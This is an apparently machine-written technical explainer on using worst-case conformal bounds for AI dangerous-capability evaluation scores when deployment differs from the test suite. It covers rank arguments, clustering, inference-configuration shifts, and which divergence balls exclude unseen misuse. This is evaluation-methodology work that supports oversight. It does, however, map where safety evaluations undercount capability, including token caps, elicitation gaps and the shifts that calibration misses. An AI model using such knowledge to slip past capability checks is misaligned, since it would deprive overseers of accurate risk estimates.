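# Worst-case conformal coverage for AI capability and safety evaluations when real use differs from the test

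## Background: evaluation scores, conformal intervals and the gap to real use

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses past scores to compute a bound on the next one. The next score falls within the bound with at least a probability chosen in advance, say 90%, provided the next case comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones. A robust version of the method allows the next case to come from any distribution within a stated distance of the original. AI developers test a model on a fixed set of tasks and then release it to people who use it for other things, so the robust version is a natural candidate for working out what developers can conclude from a test result. How much they can conclude about dangerous capabilities depends mostly on the stated distance and on whether anyone can justify a figure for it.

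### How scores feed a release decision

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would help cause serious harm, such as planning how to acquire a pathogen or writing a working exploit for a browser flaw. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reserves the word "dangerous" for a capability that "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". The evaluator puts together an evaluation suite (a fixed set of tasks or prompts), runs the model on it before release, and grades each attempt. The grade, called the dangerous-capability score, is a number that measures how far the model got.

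Developers then compare the scores with thresholds. Under most of the company policies that *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares, they use evaluation results to judge whether a model has reached capability levels that would pose severe risk. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, the company does not deploy a model at the "High" level until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks. At the "Critical" level, this requirement also covers development.

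On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that new evaluations and expert assessments had left it unable to rule out Critical cyber capability in its Astra model. It also said it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. By September 1 it had decided that Astra met the Critical threshold, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes delays to parts of the model's development and release. The company released Astra on September 3 with strengthened protections, described in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

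Developers rarely make decisions mechanically from evaluation scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports that Mythos scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where the company counts anything above 0.80 as notable. On a test of virology questions with images, the model scored 0.58, while experts averaged 0.221. On a third test, which asks for DNA fragments that would slip past the screening at gene-synthesis companies, it met every criterion for only one pathogen in ten. Anthropic concluded from the results as a whole that the model may be able to give significant help to people with basic training who want to make known weapons, and it kept the matching safeguards in place. For the higher threshold, replacing rare experts, it relied heavily on the judgement of human testers. The 0.81 score was close enough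 to 0.80 that a slightly different choice of tasks might have put it below that mark.

### What the usual error bar covers

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, requires a confidence interval or standard error beside each summary statistic. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the usual justification for these figures, which assumes that the questions are a random sample from an infinite, unseen "super-population". Under that assumption, the standard error of the mean score is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of questions, and the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is a 95% interval.

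A hypothetical evaluation has 300 tasks, each a step in a cyberattack, scored from 0 (no progress) to 1 (complete success). The model's mean score is 0.41, with a standard deviation of 0.19. The standard error is 0.19/√300, about 0.011, so the 95% interval for the mean runs from 0.39 to 0.43. This interval may be too narrow if the tasks are 30 scenarios with ten variants each, because they would carry less information than 300 separate tasks. Miller found that allowing for such clusters tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension test.

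But people wrote the 300 tasks, or picked them because they seemed hard, relevant or easy to grade, rather than sampling them from a population. For example, when OpenAI's Astra got a perfect score on a public exploit-writing benchmark, OpenAI worried about contamination, meaning that the answers might have been in the model's training data. So it built a new set from 20 recently disclosed, high-severity flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. That's a sensible way to find out whether a model can write exploits, but the set isn't a sample of what Astra's users will ask for.

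The most natural reading of the super-population is "more tasks like these". *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact questions in the suite. Generalized accuracy is performance across "the broader universe of questions similar to those in the benchmark", as described in *New Report*, a summary of the work by the US standards agency NIST. The usual interval is valid for generalized accuracy and wider than necessary for benchmark accuracy. Neither quantity is performance in real use, unless real use consists of similar questions.

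*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) distinguishes two conditions that an evaluation must meet. The sample has to be large enough to separate signal from noise, and the test inputs have to represent the deployment distribution, which is the mix of cases the model meets in real use. Failing the first condition is sampling error, the luck of the draw among similar tasks, and failing the second is distribution shift. Sampling error shrinks as the suite grows, so with 30,000 tasks in place of 300, the interval above would be a tenth as wide. The distribution shift would not change if the same people wrote the new tasks to the same plan. This shift is a practical worry as well as a theoretical one, since *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) collects 28 deployment cases in which good test results did not carry over to real usefulness.

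### Split conformal prediction and the rank argument

An interval for the mean may also not be what a safety evaluator needs. McCaslin and colleagues point out that a single dangerous output can have significant consequences, so the maximum score may deserve more weight than the average. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, gives a bound for the next individual score rather than for the mean.

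The usual form is split conformal prediction, in which the evaluator sets the bound using calibration scores kept separate from any data used to build the model or tune the grading. In most of the literature, the score is a prediction error, such as the gap between a forecast and the truth, and a bound on the error becomes an interval around the forecast. Here the score can be the dangerous-capability score itself, and an upper bound is enough because the concern is high scores.

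The recipe is short. Choose a miss rate $\alpha$, which is one minus the target coverage: 0.1 for a 90% bound. Sort the $n$ calibration scores from lowest to highest. Compute

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean "round up", and take the score in position $k$. That score is the bound.

With 19 calibration scores and $\alpha = 0.1$, $k$ is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the bound is the 18th score from the bottom, the second highest. A new score has a 90% chance of falling at or below this bound if it and the 19 calibration scores are exchangeable. Scores are exchangeable when they are equally likely in any order, so that the next case is no different in kind from the earlier ones. The new score then has a 1 in 20 chance of landing at any given rank among the 20. It exceeds the bound only when it ranks 19th or 20th from the bottom, and the chance of that is 2/20, or 0.1.

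In the general case, the new score's rank among all $n+1$ scores is likewise uniform, so it is $k$ or lower with probability $k/(n+1)$. Rounding up when choosing $k$ keeps this probability at least $1-\alpha$. If the rank is $k$ or lower, at most $k-1$ calibration scores lie below the new score, so it cannot exceed the $k$th smallest calibration score. The guarantee still holds when scores tie, because ties can be broken at random for the ranking and a new score equal to the bound counts as covered.

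The argument works for any distribution of scores, including one that is lumpy, skewed or mostly zero. It doesn't need a large sample, but a usable 90% bound ($\alpha = 0.1$) requires at least nine scores. With eight, $k$ is nine, and there is no ninth score to take. The only safe bound is then the highest possible score, which is a vacuous bound, meaning that it excludes nothing.

For the 300-task evaluation, $k$ is 301 × 0.9 rounded up, or 271. If the 271st-lowest score is 0.66, the next task of the same kind will score 0.66 or less with probability at least 90%. This bound is much higher than the top of the interval for the mean (0.43) because it accounts for the spread of single tasks. Suppose also that the developer treats any score above 0.80 as a cause for concern, and that nine of the 300 scores were above it. On this evidence, the 90% bound is well below that threshold.

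### What breaks when the next case comes from elsewhere

If the 301st case comes from a real user, the sorting and counting still hold, but the new score is no longer equally likely to take every rank, because it can't be treated as interchangeable with the old ones. If real cases tend to produce higher scores than the suite did, the new score is more likely to land in the top ranks than the argument assumes.

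Suppose that 90% of deployment cases are just like the suite, and that the other 10% come from skilled people with better tools, whose sessions all score above 0.66. The miss rate is then about 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19, so coverage drops from 90% to 81%. Extra calibration tasks from the old source would not reveal this drop, however many were added.

*Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) tested conformal intervals under mild shifts in the data, using nine standard regression datasets. The researchers split each dataset at random into thirds, fitted a model on one part, set 95% conformal intervals with another, and measured coverage on the last after reweighting it along the direction in which its inputs varied most. They repeated this 50 times per dataset. Even small amounts of reweighting often pushed coverage below 95%, sometimes far below. *Robust Validation* criticizes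 ordinary validation because a random split enforces exchangeability artificially, and so gives too optimistic a view of future data.

Standard conformal sets for language models also cover too little when the subject matter changes. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) starts from this finding and tests a correction on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) kept the task distribution fixed across four datasets and eight small models, and varied only the sampling temperature (how random the model's word choices are) and the quantization (how coarsely the computer stores the model's weights). Even so, calibration under matched settings substantially overstated reliability in deployment. The relevant distribution therefore depends on the model, its settings and its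 users together. Developers often change this combination on purpose. For example, Anthropic took several of its biology scores from an earlier snapshot without the usual safeguards, because the safeguarded model tends to refuse the tasks.

The robust idea is to demand coverage for a whole set of distributions at once. Draw a ball around the suite's score distribution $P_0$, containing every distribution within a chosen distance $\rho$, the radius. Then look for the smallest bound $q$ such that a score $S$ satisfies

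$$P(S \le q) \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for every } P \text{ in the ball.}$$

This $q$ is the worst-case quantile, the largest 90% point of any distribution in the ball. At radius zero the ball contains only $P_0$, and $q$ is the ordinary 90% point. As the radius grows, $q$ increases until it becomes vacuous. The key figure in the 300-task example is the break-even radius, at which $q$ passes 0.80 and the reassuring conclusion no longer holds. Maxime Cauchois, Suyash Gupta, Alnur Ali and John Duchi circulated the proposal in 2020 and published it in a journal in 2024. They measured distance with f-divergences, a family built from the ratio of two distributions' probabilities, and proved that coverage holds, up to a small correction for sample size, whenever the true shift is no larger than the chosen radius. The theorem does not supply the radius, but they also offered a way to estimate one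 from data and called that part of the work "well-motivated, but still heuristic".

### Has anyone used it on dangerous-capability scores?

As of early December 2026, no published dangerous-capability evaluation seems to report a conformal bound, standard or robust. Anthropic gives means with bootstrap intervals for some of its biology tests. The bootstrap estimates sampling error by redrawing the observed scores many times, and reporting these intervals would be acceptable under the STREAM standard.

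The closest work concerns harmful outputs rather than capability. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) bounds how many responses can be sampled from a model before an unsafe one appears, with a 90% target, and tests the method on prompts that tend to draw out toxic text. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability of a harmful answer to a given prompt, using Clopper-Pearson intervals, a classical method for proportions. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) includes a table that pairs categories of AI risk with conformal remedies. The table lists a validity guarantee for poor calibration and reliable prediction sets for human-AI interaction, but leaves the entries for misaligned objectives and security blank.

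This gap may be partly habit, since conformal methods were developed for prediction and evaluators mostly report averages. Anyone who wants a robust bound on a dangerous-capability score has to combine theorems that hold for scores in general with experiments on other kinds of data. The theorems still apply because they don't depend on what a score measures. The experiments are weaker support, because a radius that was adequate for a regression dataset is little guide to how far real use of a model will differ from a test of 300 cyberattack tasks.

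## Stating the claim: which score, which population, which kind of coverage

Before computing a bound on "the next score", an evaluator has to decide what to score, where the next case comes from and what the 90% refers to. In the example below, grouping the same 300 scores differently nearly doubles the bound.

The example is a hypothetical model, weaker than the one in the earlier illustration, that makes one attempt at each of 300 independent cyberattack tasks. Each task has a list of milestones, such as getting a password or reading a protected file, and the score is the share of milestones that the model reaches. The developer treats anything above 0.80 as alarming and sets $\alpha$ to 0.1. Counting from the lowest score, the top of the list includes these values:

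| Position | 271 | 282 | 286 | 290 | 297 | 298 | 299 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

With 300 scores, $k$ is 271, so the ordinary 90% bound is 0.42, about half the alarm level. Three scores are above 0.80.

### Graded scores or a rate

If the evaluator had recorded only whether the model finished each task, every score would be 0 or 1, and so would the bound. With 29 successes, the 271st score would be 0, so the bound would be 0. One more success would raise the bound to 1, which excludes no possible score.

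Graded scores avoid this jump, but they depend heavily on how the grading is done. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, completed 22 steps on average and finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts. It therefore scores 0.69 if measured by the average share of steps completed and 0.3 if measured by pass rate.

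The order of the steps also affects the score. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on the technology that runs industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the institute cautioned that the failure doesn't necessarily show weakness at attacking industrial systems. A model may reach few milestones because of one early obstacle, and it could score much higher if a skilled user helped it past that obstacle.

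The alternative is to keep pass/fail results and bound the success rate. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat absence as a one-sided hypothesis test. The evaluator picks a success rate $p_0$ that would matter, runs $n$ independent trials, and concludes that the true rate is below $p_0$ only if so few successes would be improbable at a true rate of $p_0$ or higher. They applied this test to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative findings used too few trials for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

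In the 300-task example, three scores are above 0.80, which gives an exact 95% upper limit of about 2.6% on the rate of such scores. For a developer worried about scores that high, this limit addresses the concern more directly than a 90% bound of 0.42. The rank argument gives a similar figure. The 297th-lowest score is 0.79, and the next score will be at or below it with probability at least 297/301, or 98.7%.

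Rates are as exposed to distribution shift as quantiles, but a robust bound on a rate needs its own calculation. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested a relative of conformal prediction that controls average error, using language models that extract data, classify text and answer questions. Kotte calibrated the method on one dataset and applied it to another where the model's ordinary error rate exceeded the target. The method missed its target in 14 of 16 such transfers.

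### What counts as one case

The bound of 0.42 applies to one attempt at one new task, but an attacker may try several times. If Mythos Preview's attempts at The Last Ones were independent, each with a 30% chance of success, five attempts would include at least one complete takeover 83% of the time. An evaluator who expects five attempts should run each calibration task five times and calibrate on the best result.

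Published results sometimes leave it unclear what they are counting. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had drawn a response more harmful than a standard refusal. This gives a rate per prompt, but users receive responses, and readers can't calculate the rate per response from the published figures. Kaur also warns against counting an adaptive attacker's probes separately. If an expert sends a hundred prompts, each based on the previous answer, the whole campaign is one trial.

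The largest unit is the release itself. A developer may want to know the chance of at least one alarming score among the next $N$ independent tasks, which is

$$1 - F(0.8)^N,$$

where $F(0.8)$ is the probability that a single task scores 0.80 or less. If this probability is 99%, matching 297 out of 300, then 100 tasks produce at least one alarming score with probability 63%. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies the same formula to queries that might draw harmful outputs. A release that receives a million queries has to allow for the one-in-a-million query, which no ordinary evaluation is large enough to contain. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) therefore extrapolates from the ten highest evaluation scores. Extrapolating in this way adds an assumption about the shape of the tail to the assumption that the queries come from the same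 source.

All these figures also depend on the tasks being independent. Evaluators often write tasks in families, with one scenario and several variants, while a real user is likely to bring a new scenario. The pooled scores are then not exchangeable with the new one, as Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, explain. They restore the guarantee by giving each family equal weight and counting the new case as one more family. With $K$ families of $m$ tasks each, the bound is the score in position

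$$\lceil (1-\alpha)(K+1)m \rceil.$$

If the 300 tasks came from 30 families of ten, the bound would be the 279th score. With ten families of 30, it would be the 297th, so the bound would rise from 0.42 to 0.79. With fewer than nine families, the 90% bound is vacuous, for the same reason as with fewer than nine independent scores.

Clustering also makes coverage vary more from one calibration set to another. Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, proves that in large samples it multiplies the variance of coverage by

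$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho_I,$$

where $\rho_I$ measures how strongly tasks in one family tend to fall on the same side of the cutoff. The effective sample size is $n/D$. With 30 families of ten and a $\rho_I$ of 0.3, $D$ is 3.7, so the 300 tasks carry about as much information as 81 independent ones.

Miller's correction for the mean uses the correlation between the scores themselves, which can be misleading here. On a reading-comprehension dataset, Noonan estimated a correlation of about zero between the scores of questions on the same paragraph, but 0.064 when each score was recorded only as above or below the 90th percentile. The effective size also depends on the quantile. In a collection of documents, the same 1,000 rows were equivalent to about 217 independent rows for a cutoff at the median and about 621 for a cutoff at the 95th percentile. An evaluator should therefore calculate the effective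 size at the quantile the claim uses. The 300-task example needs no correction because every task has its own scenario.

### Whose use counts as deployment

Most of a model's sessions come from ordinary users, so a bound over all sessions mainly describes them. Suppose one session in 10,000 comes from someone trying to break into a network. Even if all of those sessions scored above 0.42, they would lower overall coverage by at most 0.01 percentage points. A developer worried about attackers needs a claim about attackers' sessions alone, for a stated skill level and period.

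There is much more evidence about ordinary users than about attackers. Kaur compared two public benchmarks of harmful prompts with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Average text similarity was 0.18 between prompts within the benchmarks and 0.057 between benchmark prompts and real queries. So the benchmarks don't represent ordinary traffic, but their designers never meant them to. It is unknown how closely they resemble real attacks, because Kaur knew of no large public collection of attack traffic. Attackers also adapt their prompts to whatever works, so a fixed distribution describes those prompts poorly.

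A company's own AI agents are another population. They work on tasks that staff give them, possibly with broader access than customers get, and they can start before any public release. Customer logs reveal little about this work. OpenAI's August restrictions on Astra applied to internal work, and California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks that cover internal deployment (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*).

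Regulators can ask for more than one of these populations. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires strong elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or further training to get a model's best performance. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), this elicitation has to match both the capabilities of those who might misuse the model and the model's expected use. One calibration set will rarely represent both, so a developer may need two sets and two bounds.

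### The configuration that produced the scores

A change of inference settings can break calibration even when the population is fixed. Achref Doula and Max Mühlhäuser measured this in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*. They tested eight models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters in 12 configurations, combining three levels of quantization with four temperatures. They set conformal bounds with a 90% target under one configuration and measured coverage under another.

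The worst results came on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. For deployment at 4-bit quantization and a temperature of 0.5, coverage averaged 90.2% across the models when calibration used the same configuration. It averaged 63.9% when calibration used one of the other 11 configurations, and 50.8% with the worst of those. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, the corresponding figures were 91.2%, 82.7% and 78.9%. The mismatch had a mild effect on a dataset of phone commands, and on a text-classification dataset some models fell well below the target while others exceeded it. Doula and Mühlhäuser found no simple order of settings from safe to unsafe. When they calibrated under all 12 configurations and used the largest threshold, coverage returned to the target in nearly every case, but the lists of candidate answers were longer.

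These percentages probably don't carry over to milestone scores. The audit's main score is one minus the probability that the model gives to the right answer, and temperature rescales that probability directly. In a cyberattack task, temperature changes the score only by changing what the model does. But agents have more settings that can differ between test and use, including their tools and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) they may process.

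The token limit alone can greatly affect results. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the AI Security Institute capped each task at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time, and acknowledged that the cap understates what models can do. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under the cap, and also solved the sixth on every attempt without it.

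The claim should also name the exact version of the model. When the institute tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview, the model completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three, and Cooling Tower in three of ten, up from none. With so few attempts, some of the difference could be luck, but a bound set on the earlier version would have been weak evidence about the later one.

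The AI Security Institute estimated that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an 80% success rate on cyber tasks that human experts finish in 16 minutes, and it limited this estimate to its own test setup, the token cap and tasks that resemble those in its suite. An equally careful claim for the 300-task example would be that one attempt at a new task from the same source will score 0.42 or less with probability at least 90%, if the model version, tools, token limit and temperature are the same.

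### Average coverage and coverage for this calibration set

That 90% is marginal coverage, an average over the next task and over all the calibration sets the evaluator might have drawn. The evaluator has only one calibration set, and the bound computed from that set may have higher or lower coverage. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) describes this calibration-conditional coverage as varying across calibration draws but fixed once calibration is complete.

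If the tasks are independent draws from one distribution and scores never tie, the size of this variation is known exactly. Replace each score by the fraction of the population that scores below it. These fractions are uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the original scores. The coverage of the bound is then the 271st smallest of 300 uniform numbers, and the $k$th smallest of $n$ uniform numbers follows the distribution

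$$\text{Beta}(k,\; n+1-k),$$

as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) sets out. For Beta(271, 30), the mean is 271/301, just over 90%, and the standard deviation is 1.7 percentage points. About 47% of calibration sets give coverage below 90%, and one in twenty gives less than about 87%.

An evaluator who wants a guarantee for the particular calibration set in hand can use a higher score from the list as the bound. The 282nd score is the lowest that gives at least 90% coverage with 99% confidence, which raises the bound from 0.42 to 0.52. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) calls this kind of guarantee a calibration-conditional certificate. It accounts only for chance in sampling the calibration set, so a shift in the population would undermine the 0.52 bound just as it would the 0.42 bound.

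Marginal coverage suits decisions that a developer makes many times by the same procedure. For example, a company might test every new checkpoint on fresh tasks, set a bound each time, and send any later session that exceeds it to a reviewer. Some bounds would be too low and others too high, but the overall miss rate would stay near or below 10% as long as the population didn't change. A developer making a single decision to open access to more users can't rely on this averaging, so the certificate is the better choice there. The certificate can help the developer estimate how often sessions from a similar group will exceed a given score and how many reviewers it will need.

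### The next case and the best case

The decisions that safety frameworks describe usually depend on whether a model can do something at all. Dangerous-capability evaluations test models at "the upper limit of their abilities", as the AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* puts it. "The model cannot do X" is a claim about the best result anyone could get from it with good prompts, tools and enough attempts. A bound on the next draw from a fixed setup gives little information about that best result.

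In the 300-task example, the two questions have different answers. The model will probably score 0.42 or less on the next task, but it has already scored 0.95 on one task and passed the alarm level on two more. If the developer's threshold is about what the model can do, those three results should be examined closely whatever the 90% bound is. That bound leaves out the top tenth of scores, so it is badly suited to clearing a model under such a threshold.

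Kaur quantifies the asymmetry between finding a dangerous output and finding none. If an evaluator reproduces a dangerous output with a procedure that has a 5% chance of a false positive, the odds that the model can produce it rise by a factor of 20. But a run with no dangerous outputs, however long, barely changes the odds that the model could produce one under another form of elicitation. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) also lists the inability to establish upper bounds on capabilities among the fundamental limits of current evaluations.

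That doesn't rule out every argument from inability. *Safety Cases* (2024) says such arguments can be strong if developers show a large margin of safety, which is needed because better tools may raise a model's capability after release. It gives GPT-2 as an example of a model that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A conformal bound could support a case like that if strong elicitation had left all 300 scores near zero, although most of the support would then come from the low maximum score.

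A next-case bound is more useful as a trigger for adding protections. Stelling and colleagues describe a structure for frameworks in which a developer must meet a matching standard of protection once a measured indicator of risk reaches a threshold. A high bound could be one such indicator, but a low bound would not be enough to justify removing protections. A developer also has no basis for choosing between 90% and 99.9% coverage until it has stated what probability of harm it will accept. All 12 company frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded scored below 25% for defining a risk tolerance, and they found that thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" with no measurable condition.

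## Choosing which shifts the ball contains

The choice of distance determines which differences between the test suite and deployment a robust bound covers. A radius of 0.1 in total variation allows a tenth of deployment to consist of anything, while the same radius in KL divergence excludes any kind of case that has zero probability under the suite's distribution.

### Reweighting the cases the suite already has

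KL (Kullback-Leibler) and chi-square divergence both compare how common each case is in the two distributions. Let $w(z)$ be the probability of case $z$ in deployment divided by its probability under $P_0$, the distribution that the suite's tasks come from. A ratio of 2 means that the case is twice as common in deployment. An f-divergence applies a penalty function $f$ to this ratio and averages the result over the suite's distribution:

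$$D_f(P\,\|\,P_0) = \mathbb{E}_{P_0}\big[f(w(Z))\big].$$

The function $f$ is convex and $f(1)=0$, so the divergence is zero when no frequency changes. Setting $f(t)=t\ln t$ gives KL divergence. For chi-square, Cauchois and colleagues use $f(t)=(t-1)^2/2$, while Ai and Ren (2024), in *Not all distributional shifts are equal*, use $(t-1)^2$. The same shift therefore has twice the divergence under Ai and Ren's definition, so a reported chi-square radius is hard to interpret without its formula.

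Both divergences allow the mix of cases to change in deployment, but chi-square penalizes increases in very rare cases much more heavily. Suppose attacks on industrial controllers make up one in a million of the tasks the suite's authors would write, but 1% of real sessions. If nothing else changes, the KL divergence is only about 0.08, while the chi-square divergence is about 50.

A simpler option is to limit the ratio $w$ itself. *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2024) describes a ball that contains every distribution for which $w$ stays between two constants, $a$ and $b$. Statisticians use such limits in sensitivity analysis, which measures how far a hidden difference between two groups could change a result. An evaluator who can argue that no kind of task is more than twice as common in deployment as in the suite would set $b=2$.

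### Replacing cases and moving them

Total variation is the smallest share of probability that someone would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Formally, pair each suite case $Z_1$ with a deployment case $Z_2$ so that as few pairs as possible differ:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P_0,P)=\inf \Pr(Z_1\neq Z_2),$$

where the infimum runs over all ways of pairing. A ball with a total variation radius of 0.05 lets deployment replace one case in 20 with anything, including a complete success at the most harmful task imaginable.

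Infinity-Wasserstein distance also pairs the cases, but it limits how far each one moves. Two distributions are within $\varepsilon$ if some pairing leaves no pair more than $\varepsilon$ apart. For scores, this distance equals the largest gap between matching quantiles. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact in its proofs. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, every score can rise by 0.05. A slightly better tool or a higher token limit might have roughly this effect.

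Rare large jumps are a problem for this distance. If every suite score were below 0.2 and one session in a thousand reached 0.9, $\varepsilon$ would have to exceed 0.7 for the ball to contain this shift, even though a total variation radius of 0.001 could be enough.

A Lévy-Prokhorov ball allows small movements and rare jumps together. It contains the distributions for which some pairing satisfies

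$$\Pr\big(|Z_1-Z_2|>\varepsilon\big)\le\rho.$$

Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, show that a distribution belongs to this ball exactly when its cases have the form

$$Z_2=(Z_1+N)\,\mathbf{1}\{B=0\}+C\,\mathbf{1}\{B=1\}.$$

Here $N$ is a nudge no larger than $\varepsilon$, $B$ equals 1 with probability at most $\rho$, and $C$ can be anything. So each case moves by at most $\varepsilon$, except for up to a share $\rho$ of cases that may move anywhere. Setting $\varepsilon=0$ gives the total variation ball, and $\rho=0$ gives the infinity-Wasserstein ball.

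The variables can all depend on one another, so the cases whose scores can change by any amount need not be a random selection. They could be exactly the sessions in which an expert took over from the model at the first obstacle. For the 300-task evaluation, $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\rho=0.02$ would mean that 2% of real sessions can get any score and the rest score up to 0.05 higher than the test.

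When the scale has a top, allowing every score to move can make the bound vacuous, because the bound rises by $\varepsilon$ and may already be near the top. In an image-classification test with scores between 0 and 1, Long and colleagues added 0.03 to the threshold to allow for sampling error. In 6% of trials this pushed the threshold above 1, so the method returned all 1,000 possible labels. A margin for distribution shift can have the same effect. The 98.7% bound in the 300-task example is 0.79, so an $\varepsilon$ of 0.21 would raise it to 1 and make it vacuous.

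### Misuse that the suite never tried

KL and chi-square balls of finite radius exclude any deployment distribution that gives positive probability to a case with zero probability under the suite's distribution. A case with probability $p_0$ under the suite and $p$ in deployment adds $p_0 f(p/p_0)$ to the divergence. For small $p_0$, this term is $p\ln(p/p_0)$ for KL and roughly $p^2/(2p_0)$ for chi-square. As $p_0$ shrinks towards zero with $p>0$ fixed, both terms grow without limit, the chi-square term much faster. At $p_0=0$ both divergences are infinite.

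To avoid this, $P$ must be absolutely continuous with respect to $P_0$, which means that it gives zero probability to everything that has zero probability under $P_0$. A cap on the ratio imposes the same condition. The Lévy-Prokhorov ball does not, and Aolaritei and colleagues present this as an important feature. A total variation ball doesn't impose it either, because a new case with probability $p$ adds at most $p$ to the distance.

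This restriction matters a great deal for dangerous capabilities. For example, the 300 tasks might cover attacks on company networks and have authors who would never have thought of medical implants. If one deployment session in 100,000 involves an attack on an implant, that adds only 0.00001 to the total variation distance but makes the KL divergence between the test and deployment distributions infinite. No finite KL radius is large enough to include this deployment. A developer who reports robustness "to all shifts within a KL radius of 1" has therefore assumed that nobody will attempt a kind of task that the suite could not have included.

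### Radii as shares of the suite

Few people have an intuition for a KL radius of 1. One way to get a feel for such numbers is to calculate the distance for a very simple shift, in which deployment consists of only a share $\delta$ of the suite's cases, in their original proportions. The ratio $w$ is then $1/\delta$ for the cases that remain and zero for the rest. Putting these values into the definitions gives

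$$\mathrm{TV}=1-\delta,\qquad \mathrm{KL}=\ln\frac{1}{\delta},\qquad \chi^2=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{\delta}-1\right),$$

with $f(t)=(t-1)^2/2$ for chi-square.

| Share of the suite's cases that remain ($\delta$) | Equivalent in a 300-task suite | Total variation | KL | Chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 270 tasks | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| 1/3 | 100 tasks | 0.67 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 3 tasks | 0.99 | 4.61 | 49.5 |

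A KL radius of about 1.1 is therefore large enough to include a deployment that uses only a third of the suite. In the last row, deployment could consist entirely of tasks like the three that scored above 0.80.

The simple shift sets the radius, but the ball contains many other shifts of that size, and some are worse. In the first row, deployment drops a tenth of the cases. Tasks like the three alarming ones make up 1% of the suite, and dropping other tasks could raise their share to 1.1% at most. Yet the KL ball of the same radius includes distributions in which they make up about 8% of deployment. The figure is about 4% for the chi-square ball and 11% for total variation. An evaluator who believes that deployment is a selection of the suite's cases should use the capped ratio, with $a=0$ and $b=1/\delta$, because it keeps the share to at most 1.1%.

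Total variation is a particularly poor choice for this kind of shift. A total variation ball allows a share of cases equal to its radius to change arbitrarily. A 90% bound becomes vacuous once that share reaches the 10% miss rate, and even the mildest shift in the table has a total variation of 0.10.

### From cases to scores

So far a "case" could be a prompt, a whole session or a score. Coverage depends only on scores, so the relevant ball is the one around the suite's score distribution. But real data often consist of prompts, and an evaluator may find it easier to argue about tasks and users than about scores.

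For f-divergences, Cauchois and colleagues use the data-processing inequality to relate shifts in cases to shifts in scores. If the joint distribution of prompts and outcomes shifts by at most $\rho$, so does the distribution of scores. This is because the ratio of a score's deployment frequency to its test frequency is an average of the ratios for the cases that produce it, and a convex penalty on an average is never larger than the average penalty. For example, suppose two equally common tasks always score 0.4, and deployment doubles the frequency of one and drops the other. Their ratios are 2 and 0, which average to 1, so the score distribution doesn't change. A bound that holds for every score distribution within $\rho$ of the test distribution therefore holds for every shift in cases of at most $\rho$.

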